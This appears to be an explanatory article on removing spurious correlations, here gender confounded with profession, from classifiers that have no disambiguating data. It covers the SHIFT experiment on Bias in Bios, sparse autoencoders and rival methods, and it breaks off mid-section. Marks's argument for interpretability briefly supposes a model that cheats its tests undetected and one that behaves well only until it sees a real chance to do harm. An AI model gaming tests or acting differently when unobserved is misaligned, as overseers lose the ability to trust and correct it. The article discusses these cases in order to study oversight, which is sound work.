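# Removing spurious correlations from classifiers without disambiguating data, as a test of interpretability

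## The problem of confounded training data and the tools used on it

A text classifier is a program that learns to sort documents into categories from labeled examples. Suppose someone trains one to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, and every professor in the training examples is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier can get every example right by using either profession or gender. The developer may only discover that it learned to use gender when it labels a male nurse as a professor.

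In confounded data like these, two properties vary together, so nobody can tell from the data alone which one accounts for the labels. Machine-learning researchers usually call such patterns spurious correlations and have written a great deal about removing them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that nearly all of that work assumes at least some labelled examples that break the pattern. Since 2024 researchers have used the harder case, with no such examples, as a test of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. The test is whether a person who looks inside the classifier, and understands some of what is there, can stop it from using gender when nothing in its training data shows that gender is the wrong thing to use.

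The *intended signal* is the property that people want the classifier to use, here profession. A *spurious cue* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that people do not want the classifier to use, here gender. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on what people want the classifier to do. Someone who wanted a gender classifier could train on the same biographies with the same labels, and profession would then be the spurious cue. This is roughly why the labels cannot show which property is intended. Marks and colleagues stress that an unintended signal is a problem because it is unintended, however well it predicts the label.

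The *ambiguous set* is the labelled data in which the cue and the intended signal always agree, so it contains only male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set* contains all four combinations of gender and profession in equal numbers. *Disambiguating data* are labelled examples in which the cue and the signal disagree, such as a male nurse labelled "nurse", so the labels show which one is right.

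| Group | In the ambiguous set? | Answer of the profession rule | Answer of the gender rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | yes | professor | professor |
| Female nurses | yes | nurse | nurse |
| Male nurses | no | nurse | professor |
| Female professors | no | professor | nurse |

A classifier that uses only gender scores 100% on the ambiguous set and 50% on the balanced set, where it gets two groups right and two wrong. An average can obscure this failure when it is partial. A classifier that labels 90% of people correctly in three groups and 30% in the fourth still averages 75% across the groups. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four group accuracies. A coin flip would get about 50% in every group, so a worst-group accuracy far below 50% means the classifier does worse than guessing on at least one group.

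The method under test has no access to the balanced set, which researchers use only to score it. They do give the balanced set to some comparison methods to learn how much is achievable. An *oracle* is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the true labels. A *skyline* is any comparison method with access to information that the tested method lacks.

### The Bias in Bios corpus

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (2019), which predates the test by five years. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the corpus to study how occupation classifiers treat men and women, with online recruiting in mind. They searched sixteen 2014–2018 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that begin with something like a name (two capitalised words) and continue with "is a" and a job title from an official US list of occupations. After keeping the 28 most frequent occupations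 and removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies in English. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400, partly because the team merged titles like "economics professor" into one category. Rappers are the smallest, with 1,406. The median length is 72 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The labels for these biographies come from the text itself, not from human annotators. The occupation label comes from the first sentence, which is then hidden from the classifier. In the paper's invented example, Nancy Lee "is a registered nurse", and the classifier must infer this from later sentences about her degree from Lehigh University and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender label comes from pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that a binary gender label is a simplification that erases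 some people, and that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote their own biographies.

In the full corpus, gender and occupation are only loosely correlated, but that is enough to bias a classifier. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion, and a simple classifier given only the words that occur in each text recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Marks and colleagues deliberately created the perfect confounding in the nurse and professor task by picking two occupations and leaving out male nurses and female professors. Both groups exist in the corpus, and together they make up half of the balanced set.

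In the 2019 paper, the team also deleted first names and a short list of words (such as *he*, *she*, *his*, *her*, *mr* and *mrs*), then trained new classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so random guessing would give 50%. A word-counting classifier reached 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%, and the network relied on words like *women*, *husband* and *mother*. As the paper concludes, these results show that deleting these names and words doesn't remove all the gender information. But they also suggest that most of the gender signal in these texts is in names and a dozen or so common words. The gender labels came from pronouns, so a classifier that sees the pronouns could recover them almost perfectly, while accuracy without the listed words falls to about two in three.

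In the paper's appendix, a network trained only on scrubbed biographies still put a lot of attention on the word *she* when tested on unscrubbed ones, more than a network whose training data had included *she*. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which were learned from other text and already placed *she* close to related words. A classifier that uses pretrained embeddings therefore starts with information about gender, whatever its own training data contains.

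### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Modern language models supply a much richer representation of that kind. A language model predicts the next token of a text, and on the way it turns each token, at each of its layers, into a long list of numbers. These are its *activations*, and they carry information about the token and its context. Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They took the activations from its next-to-last layer, averaged them over all the tokens of a biography to get one vector $\bar{x}$, and fitted a *linear probe* to it. A probe is a small classifier on top of a model's activations, and a linear one computes only a weighted sum,

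$$s = w \cdot \bar{x} + b,$$

and answers "nurse" if $s$ is positive and "professor" if it is negative. The language model itself stays frozen. Training picks $w$ and $b$ and nothing else, so the question of what the classifier has learned comes down to which of the many things in $\bar{x}$ the weights respond to.

Looking at the numbers one at a time doesn't answer that. A single entry in the list (a *neuron*) rarely stands for anything a person could name, because models spread concepts over combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs and couldn't tell which was present.

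A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length one, called a *feature* or, in some papers, a "latent". The number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is active on this token, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to capture. Training reduces both the distance between $x$ and its reconstruction and the total size of the $f_i$. The penalty on total size drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. In the autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and between 54 and 108 of them are active on an average token in the model's main stream of activations. These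 autoencoders learned without labels from about two billion tokens of general text. The error term accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance.

This recipe doesn't guarantee that a feature means something, so a person has to check. Marks and colleagues built an interface that shows three kinds of evidence for each feature: the tokens on which it is most active, passages of text with the active tokens shaded, and the tokens whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is switched off. One feature from the biography task is active on female-related words in biographies of women, and it makes the model more likely to predict words such as "husband" and "née". The natural interpretation is that it relates to women, so someone who wants a profession classifier would want to remove it. Another feature is active on "RN" and "nurse" and should be kept.

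The team asked volunteers to rate how interpretable various units were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among the units that mattered most in the biography task, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. The gap is large, but the raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and the team acknowledges that this choice affected the results. The team also found that raters tended to describe a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns").

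*Ablation* means switching a feature off. A researcher sets $f_i(x)$ to zero, or to its average value, and runs the rest of the model on the altered activation. Setting it to zero amounts to subtracting $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from $x$. Comparing the model's output before and after shows how much the output depended on the feature.

An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose a probe adds 1 to the score for a nursing feature, subtracts 1 for an academia feature, adds 2 for a feature of female words and subtracts 2 for a feature of male words. A female nurse then scores 1 + 2 = 3 and a male professor scores −1 − 2 = −3, both correct. A male nurse scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls him a professor. If the two gender features are ablated, he scores 1, which is correct. This edit requires someone who can tell which features are about gender, but it doesn't require a biography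 of a male nurse. SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues proposed, is essentially this edit applied to a real model.

### What counts as interpretability, and why anyone tests it on a task

Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, has since defined interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation", which is narrower than common usage. In a position paper on interpretability's practical value, Barez, Haklay and colleagues describe the field's aim simply as explaining the behaviour of deep neural networks.

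Under Marks's definition, using a linear probe only for its answers doesn't count as interpretability. The probe uses the model's internals, but the person using it needn't understand them, and the classifier works just as well or as badly whether or not anyone knows what the vector $w$ represents. The same goes for a probe trained on SAE features with a penalty that makes it use only a few of them, as long as nobody looks at which few. If a person reads the features and decides which ones the probe may use, that is interpretability in his sense. In the biography task, then, the interpretability is in the human judgement about what to remove from the probe.

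In 2025 Marks gave two worries as his reason for setting a task when the aim is to understand a network. The first is that an apparent insight may be an illusion. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, looked persuasive until 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tried them on networks with random weights and got maps that looked equally good. The second is that an insight may be true but lead to nothing useful, such as the discovery that a rounding quirk makes one phrase's vector slightly too long.

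His remedy is to apply the insight to a problem that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and to beat methods that don't use interpretability, given the same data and the same access to the model. "Make this model more honest" is such a problem, but "find the circuit behind this behaviour" isn't, because only interpretability methods could win. An illusory insight should fail when somebody builds on it. If an insight instead solves a problem that no other method can, even a toy problem, that is some evidence that it is real and of a kind that matters.

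Confounded training data are suited to testing interpretability because people who have only the ambiguous set have no data to train against the bad behaviour. Marks expects ordinary machine learning to do better than interpretability wherever people have such data and can see the bad behaviour in a model's outputs.

Others have moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on proxy tasks, trying the simplest methods first. DeepMind's Neel Nanda says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well a technique could reconstruct a model, but learned little from it until he started asking what the technique was good for. Barez and colleagues want interpretability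 researchers to judge insights by whether they enable concrete decisions outside the field.

One reader of Marks's argument objected that information theory proved useful far beyond its first application, and that its elegance was the best sign that it would. Marks answered that mathematics is full of elegant structures with no use, and that he would put more weight on a first working application.

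He wants more interpretability researchers, though not all of them, to attempt such demonstrations. He doesn't claim that the biography task resembles a problem anyone has, or that SHIFT is the best way to solve it when any method is allowed. He concedes that someone free to collect or generate biographies that isolate gender would do better than SHIFT, and that outside research, people should probably try to get better data first. He is also unsure whether interpretability helps to *discover* a spurious correlation, although Marks and colleagues had presented SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the cue beforehand. The task impressed him because it involved removing a known cue without labels that isolate it.

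Even this modest version depends heavily on the words "nobody else". Marks asks researchers to beat every existing rival method, including any they haven't heard of, and no one can be certain they have done this.

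## What theory says about learning from perfectly confounded labels

A short argument does rule out one large class of rival methods, those that learn only from the ambiguous set. Here $y$ is profession (+1 for a nurse, −1 for a professor) and $z$ is gender (+1 for a woman, −1 for a man). In the ambiguous set $z = y$ for everyone, so the profession rule and the gender rule give the same answer on every training biography, and any score computed from a rule's answers and the labels is the same for both. Held-out data from the same source don't help, because they also lack male nurses and female professors.

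A learner will still end up with one rule or the other, or a blend, because training also depends on the architecture, the starting weights and any penalty on complexity. But the result can't depend on which rule the developer wants, since a developer who wants a profession classifier and one who wants a gender classifier would supply the same files and get the same classifier back. Any answer about a male nurse or a female professor is right for one developer and wrong for the other. If the classifier gets a share $d$ of these people right for the first developer, it gets $1-d$ right for the second, so its accuracy on them is 50% or less for at least one developer. These people make up half of the balanced set, so the two developers' accuracies on that set can average at most 75%.

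### How learners choose when the labels can't

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If this performance is the only criterion, the choice among those predictors is arbitrary, even when one of them is the predictor people want. The team varied incidental choices, such as the random seed, in pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, models with similar scores on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests, which each probe one particular behaviour.

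Which cue a network learns is arbitrary from the developer's point of view but follows a consistent pattern. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built image sets in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. They trained three kinds of network on these sets and tested them on images where the cues disagreed. With simple shapes, all three kinds relied almost completely on colour. With photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and the ranking held over ten random starts. The researchers argue that a cue with a short description corresponds to far more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one, so training is more likely to land on it. An earlier paper, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), also found that networks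 relied more on a low-level cue than on an abstract one when both were equally present, and suggests that they learn the low-level cue faster.

This probably means that a classifier trained on the biographies will rely on pronouns, since a few pronouns are a simpler cue than the vocabulary of two professions. In the face experiment, ethnicity, gender and age together couldn't account for the networks' perfect score on data like the training set, so the networks may have used a further cue that nobody had labelled. A developer who thinks there are two candidate rules may likewise have missed a third.

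The developer also can't tell from the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set which rule it learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the standard test, which uses examples where the cues indicate different labels. The developer labels these examples once according to each cue and checks which labelling the classifier's answers match. The ambiguous set contains no such examples.

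### Why reweighting has nothing to work on

Most methods for removing spurious correlations look for the training examples that break the pattern and give them more weight. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the share of such examples as what a learner can exploit to avoid the cue. In the notation used here the share is

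$$\rho = 1 - P(y = z),$$

and in the ambiguous set it is zero.

Even a small amount of disambiguating data can help. Waterbirds is a standard test set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most of its images show water birds over water or land birds over land, but 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) proposes a way to find such images without group labels. Using this method to rebalance the training data raises worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels are used.

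Without those images the arithmetic breaks down. A reweighting method multiplies the average loss of each group by a chosen weight, but a group with no members has no average loss. Worst-group training, usually called Group DRO, tries to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f).$$

On the ambiguous biographies, the maximum covers only male professors and female nurses, and a rule that uses only gender classifies both groups perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure a lack of *positivity*, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination has some chance of occurring.

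Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed the 240 exceptions from Waterbirds and tried the standard methods. Ordinary training got a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%. Just Train Twice, which puts more weight on the examples a first model got wrong, got 26.5%, and Group DRO got 47.1%. Guessing would get 50%. Group DRO's average over all the test images was only 55.6%, so it had probably moved towards guessing and hadn't learned much about birds. The same methods did better on celebrity photographs where the label was an open mouth and the cue was lipstick. Even ordinary training reached 57.0% in the worst group. Presumably the networks were less biased against the intended signal there, but a developer with only the ambiguous set couldn't have known this.

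Some methods described as working without group labels still use them indirectly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* notes that people usually choose when to intervene in training by checking against validation data with group labels. On the original Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scores 86.7% in the worst group if its settings are tuned for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, but 62.5% if they are tuned for average accuracy.

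### A worked example

The failure is easy to compute in a toy version of the biography task. Suppose each biography yields two measurements,

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = 2z + n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The first measures how much the text sounds like nursing, and the second how female its words are. Gender comes through twice as strongly as profession.

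In the ambiguous set, nurses centre on the point (1, 2) and professors on (−1, −2), with the same round cloud of noise around each. The best rule for telling such clouds apart weights the measurements in proportion to the centres, so it answers "nurse" when $x_1 + 2x_2$ is positive. Substituting the definitions gives

$$x_1 + 2x_2 = y + 4z + n_1 + 2n_2.$$

The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. For a female nurse, the rest of the sum is 5, so the rule is right 98.7% of the time. For a male nurse, it is 1 − 4 = −3, so the rule is right only when the noise exceeds 3, which happens 9.0% of the time.

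| Rule | Accuracy when $y = z$ | Accuracy when $y \neq z$ | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 2), the best on ambiguous data | 98.7% | 9.0% | 53.9% |
| $x_2$ only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| $x_1$ only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Dropping $x_2$ gives 84.1% accuracy in every group. No classifier using these two measurements could do better on the balanced set, because $x_2$ contains no information about profession there.

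In this example, the intended rule gets 84.1% on new ambiguous data and the unintended rule gets 98.7%, so a developer who picks the model with the best validation score will discard the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such *structural* failures, in which the desired predictor does worse on training-type data, from failures of underspecification, in which it does just as well. When both rules make no errors, the problem is underspecification. When the intended signal is harder to read than the cue, the failure is also structural, and more data of the same kind makes choosing the wrong rule more certain.

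Someone might try to strip gender out of the measurements before training. Linear concept erasure does this by removing whatever direction in the data covaries with the gender labels. On the ambiguous set, though, $z$ and $y$ are the same column of numbers:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = (1, 2).$$

Removing the direction (1, 2) therefore removes all the linear information about profession as well. The direction (2, −1) survives, and along it

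$$2x_1 - x_2 = 2(y - z) + 2n_1 - n_2.$$

The first term is zero for everyone in the ambiguous set. Nurses and professors now both average zero, so a retrained classifier has nothing to fit.

The surviving direction still distinguishes male nurses from female professors. The value of $2(y - z)$ is 4 for a male nurse and −4 for a female professor, so a threshold at zero would separate these two groups with 96.3% accuracy. But the training data contains no labelled members of either group, so the classifier can't learn which group is on which side of the threshold. A single labelled male nurse would usually be enough to determine this, although female nurses and male professors would remain indistinguishable along this direction.

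Erasure fails here because the gender labels came from the ambiguous set. With gender labels from balanced data, the covariance would be (0, 2), so erasure would remove $x_2$ and leave $x_1$, and training on the ambiguous set would then give the 84.1% rule. Ablating $x_2$ by hand gives the same result without balanced data, but it requires knowing that $x_2$ measures gender, and that information isn't in the training set.

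### What can break the tie

If two candidate rules are known, the missing information is a single bit: which one is intended. There are several ways to get it.

| Route | What it adds to the ambiguous set | Difficulty when the cue always matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Several environments | Labelled data from sources where the cue predicts the label to different degrees | At least one source must contain disambiguating data |
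| Unlabelled inputs | Biographies of male nurses and female professors, without labels | They reveal where rules disagree, but not which rule is right |
| Verbal specification | A statement that the task is profession | Something must connect the words to the classifier |
| Simplicity preference | A bet that the intended rule is the simpler one | The bet is the same whichever property people want |
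| Human judgement of internals | A person's knowledge of the task, applied to parts of the model | The parts must be readable, and separate for cue and signal |

#### Several environments

*Invariant risk minimization* uses data from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals or countries. As *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) defines it, the aim is a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. In the usual cases this means that the average label, given the representation, is the same in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

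$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h].$$

A cue whose link to the label varies between environments fails this condition, and the method discards it. But if all the nurses are women and all the professors are men in every country that supplied data, gender meets the condition as well as profession does. Gender can fail only in an environment that contains some labelled male nurses or female professors, so the method can make good use of disambiguating data but can't replace them.

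Pooling data from different environments can hide which features are stable even when the confounding is far from perfect. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, for data pooled from unknown environments, there is always a second process that generates the same data but has different stable features. In their example with coloured digits, the label matches the digit's shape in 75% of the pooled training data and its colour in 85%. Shape might be the stable feature, with colour matching the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or colour might be stable, with shape matching the label 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled proportions of shape, colour and label.

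They built both versions and ran existing methods on them, using a test set where the unstable feature usually pointed to the wrong label.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from a biased first model | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

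EIIL appears to solve the first version because its built-in assumption happens to suit that benchmark, but it fails on the second. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) likewise argues that pooling the environments in graph data can make the stable part and the spurious part equally predictive, and that any algorithm then fails on one of two indistinguishable training sets.

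Lin and colleagues recommend using additional information that is easy to record, such as the time or place each example was collected. In a smile-recognition task where gender was the spurious cue, using seven other annotations of the photographs raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%. They prove that their method fails unless it can split the data so that the cue is less reliable in one part than in another. With perfect confounding no such split exists, because gender matches the label in every subset.

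#### Unlabelled inputs

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for perfectly confounded labels. It needs unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier, including cases where the cue and the signal point to different labels. Training fits every head of a network with two or more output heads to the labels, and pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs towards statistical independence. Training the heads only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on these inputs would be using the same features. With two heads, one may end up classifying birds and the other backgrounds.

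The unlabelled inputs don't show which head is right, so a person then labels the few on which the heads disagree most. With 16 such labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds in which the spurious correlation has no exceptions. With four labels, it beat two other methods that had 128.

A variation needs no new labels. In one task, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit and vehicle were perfectly confounded. Heat maps of what each head responded to showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head from a single training image. This method relied on human judgement about what a model uses, two years before SHIFT, although the demonstration was very small.

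DivDis works only if one of its heads learns the intended rule. When Lee and colleagues confounded four image types at once and trained four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy, but the best head for photographs, the hardest of the four, reached only 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for an oracle. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), a later analysis of this family of methods, found that they are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data and that adding more heads doesn't fix this in practice.

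#### Verbal specification

The word "profession" supplies the missing bit. A linear probe can't use the word because it learns only from vectors and labels, but a developer can give a biography to a language model that follows instructions and ask whether the person is a nurse or a professor. A developer who knows that gender is the problem can also delete gendered words or write biographies of male nurses. These methods don't require looking inside the classifier, so they are serious alternatives to interpretability wherever the task is easy to put into words.

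### Marks's argument from the limits of behavioural oversight

Samuel Marks's case for interpretability starts from the view that ordinary machine learning, given inputs and *behavioural oversight*, can usually produce a model that behaves well on those inputs. Behavioural oversight is any training signal that depends only on what the model outputs, such as labels, expert demonstrations, or grades from people or programs. He therefore doubts that interpretability will outperform ordinary machine learning where developers can easily produce and recognise a bad behaviour. He compares interpretability with the best possible method within this framework, whether or not anyone has invented it yet.

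Marks sees two structural obstructions to that recipe. The first is that the overseers may not know enough to judge the outputs. For example, a model may write code that cheats its tests in a way too subtle for human reviewers to catch. In his view, this obstruction alone shows only that ordinary training will struggle. Interpretability can help if the model contains knowledge that its overseers could use and can't get by questioning it.

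The second obstruction is a limit on the data developers can collect or judge. The nurse and professor task is a deliberately simple case, and Marks's more practical example is a set of chest X-rays in which all the pneumonia patients come from one hospital. His more worrying case is a model that behaves well only until it is sure it has a real opportunity to do harm. Every test its developers can build might contain some sign that the opportunity is fake, in which case no data they can gather would distinguish this model from a trustworthy one. He suggests that in such cases people could oversee the computation that leads to an answer as well as the answer itself.

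#### Discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers

When SHIFT appeared in 2024, Marks also described a formal problem that it was meant to address. Let $D$ be all the inputs that a task covers and $D_a$ the ambiguous part of them. Two classifiers are *behaviourally identical* on $D_a$ if

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_a.$$

The problem is to determine which of the two classifiers is more accurate on all of $D$. The investigator may run both on $D_a$ and examine their activations, and may use general unlabelled data such as the underlying language model's training text. The investigator may not use labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, because such examples would make the problem trivial.

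In the *hard* version, the investigator has no examples from $D$ outside $D_a$. In the *relaxed* version, the investigator also has unlabelled inputs from outside $D_a$, including ones on which the classifiers disagree. DivDis needs these unlabelled inputs, and it also needs labels for some of them when it selects a head by querying labels. Marks prefers progress on the hard version because he isn't sure that developers will have many such inputs when it matters.

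The outputs on $D_a$ are useless here by construction, so a method for the hard version needs other evidence. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case. SHIFT's setting differs somewhat because it starts with one classifier, which must be judged without a good one for comparison. Marks thinks this is harder.

One reader questioned whether SHIFT belongs in the hard version, because its sparse autoencoders are trained on a large general corpus that presumably includes male nurses and female professors. The examples that people use to interpret the features come from that corpus too. Marks replied that people could interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, since they would notice, for instance, that some features are active only on female pronouns. He conceded that the biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that is active on female pronouns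 only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis was crazy.

Marks seems right about this feature. The label covers a whole biography, while a feature is active on particular words, so a reader who knows English can tell whether it responds to "she" or to "RN", even in a text about a female nurse. But the hypothesis he dismissed repeats the original confounding at the level of a single feature, and the data don't rule it out. People reject it because they have a good sense of which concepts a language model is likely to have, and that sense is itself a prior preference from outside the data.

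That sense may fail where people need it most. Marks discusses a classifier meant to report whether statements are true, and a rival that reports whether clever people would believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check. He expects the SHIFT procedure to fail completely here, because a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to clever people" may look alike to anyone who inspects them. Telling the features apart would then be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. He advises looking for problems in which the features are easy to tell apart but the classifiers' behaviour is not.

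### How far "interpretability is necessary" follows

The opening argument proves that something from outside the ambiguous set is necessary, but not that it must come from inspecting the model's internals. One labelled example of a male nurse or one clear instruction may be enough. The hard version of Marks's problem forbids the labelled example but not the instruction. To make interpretability necessary, a researcher would have to forbid every other route, including edits to the text and gender labels from another corpus, and interpretability would then be necessary because of the test's rules.

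Looking inside the model isn't sufficient either, because the person reading the features must already know which task is intended. Two people could agree on what every feature in the biography classifier means and still ablate opposite sets of features, if one of them wanted a gender classifier. In the biography task, the person sorting the features can also recognise gender in the text and could use that knowledge in simpler ways, such as deleting the pronouns. Theory doesn't establish whether reading the features lets that person do any better, so the question can only be settled by experiments.

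## The first experiment: SHIFT on biographies of nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2024 and published the final version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. SHIFT stands for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The team trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, read through the features it relied on, and switched off those unrelated to nursing or academia. They then tested it on the balanced set.

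### The classifier before the repair

The classifier was the linear probe on Pythia-70M described earlier. The team chose the next-to-last layer because the probe did best there on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set, which is the only data a developer in this position would have.

They scored the probe twice on the balanced set, once against the profession labels and once against the gender labels, counting a prediction of "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". It got 61.9% of professions and 87.4% of genders right, so it had mostly become a gender classifier. A probe that ignored gender would get about 50% on the gender labels.

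The two scores also give the accuracy on each half of the balanced set. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. For a male nurse or a female professor, an answer that is right about one is wrong about the other. If $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ the gender accuracy, then

$$\text{accuracy on male professors and female nurses} = P + G - 50\%,$$

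$$\text{accuracy on male nurses and female professors} = P - G + 50\%.$$

The original probe scored 99.3% on the groups in its training data and 24.5% on the missing groups, male nurses and female professors. Its score on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%, so it did about equally badly on both missing groups.

### Finding the features the classifier relies on

The probe reads only one layer, but the activations there depend on everything the model computed earlier, so SHIFT looks for features throughout the model. Marks and colleagues had trained separate sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and for three places in every layer: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, which carries the running total from layer to layer. They wrote each activation as the sum of its features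 and the autoencoder's error, so that they could change any feature while the model ran.

They measured a feature's importance by its *indirect effect*, the change in some metric $m$ when the feature's activation $a$ is forced to zero and the rest of the model runs as usual:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x).$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$. The metric is low when this probability is high, so a positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature.

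Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, and each Pythia autoencoder has 32,768 of them. The cheap alternative is to use the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes when $a$ changes slightly, and assume that this rate holds all the way down to zero:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}} = -a \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This is called *attribution patching*, and one backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every feature at once. But the team found that it underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they used a slower version, *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value:

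$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{\frac{k}{10} a}.$$

The invented probe from the first section shows why the average helps. It gave a female nurse a score of 3, with 1 from a nursing feature and 2 from a feature of female words. If the probability of "nurse" is the logistic function of the score, the metric for her is 0.049. Removing the female-words feature lowers the score to 1 and raises the metric to 0.313, an exact effect of 0.265. Attribution patching estimates only 0.095, because the classifier is so confident at a score of 3 that small changes in the score barely change the metric. Averaging the ten gradients gives a much closer estimate of 0.287.

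Ablating the nursing feature instead has an exact effect of 0.078. Both effects are positive because both features help the classifier on the ambiguous set. The developer can use attribution to measure how much the classifier uses each feature, but not to determine which features it ought to use.

Marks and colleagues summed each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value. Marks calls this cut-off arbitrary. The team calls the result a *circuit* because it also records the connections between features, though SHIFT uses only the list of features.

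In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) timed SHIFT at 258 seconds on Pythia-70M and 908 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, a model over a hundred times larger. These figures exclude the time people spend reading the features.

### Reading, ablating and retraining

In the second step, the team used Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, to review each of the 67 features by hand. The example passages there come from a large general corpus, not from the biographies. The team judged 55 of the features irrelevant to telling nurses from professors.

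One of the 55 is the "husband" and "née" feature mentioned earlier, number 22,029 in the dictionary for one of the attention layers. Many others detect gendered pronouns or names. The "RN" and "nurse" feature, number 31,098 in one of the residual-stream dictionaries, stayed. Only a few features in the circuit concerned profession, including one for passages about science and academia. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which traced circuits for the same kind of classifier using different autoencoders, also reports only a few profession features, but its wording is so close to the original paper's that it adds little independent support.

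The judge is told to remove whatever is irrelevant to the task and doesn't have to name the spurious cue, so the same procedure could in principle remove a cue that nobody suspected.

In the third step, the team set the 55 features to zero and let the model recompute everything downstream of them. Removing a feature for "she" in an early layer can therefore also weaken later features that the model builds from it. The team did not change the probe's weights at this stage.

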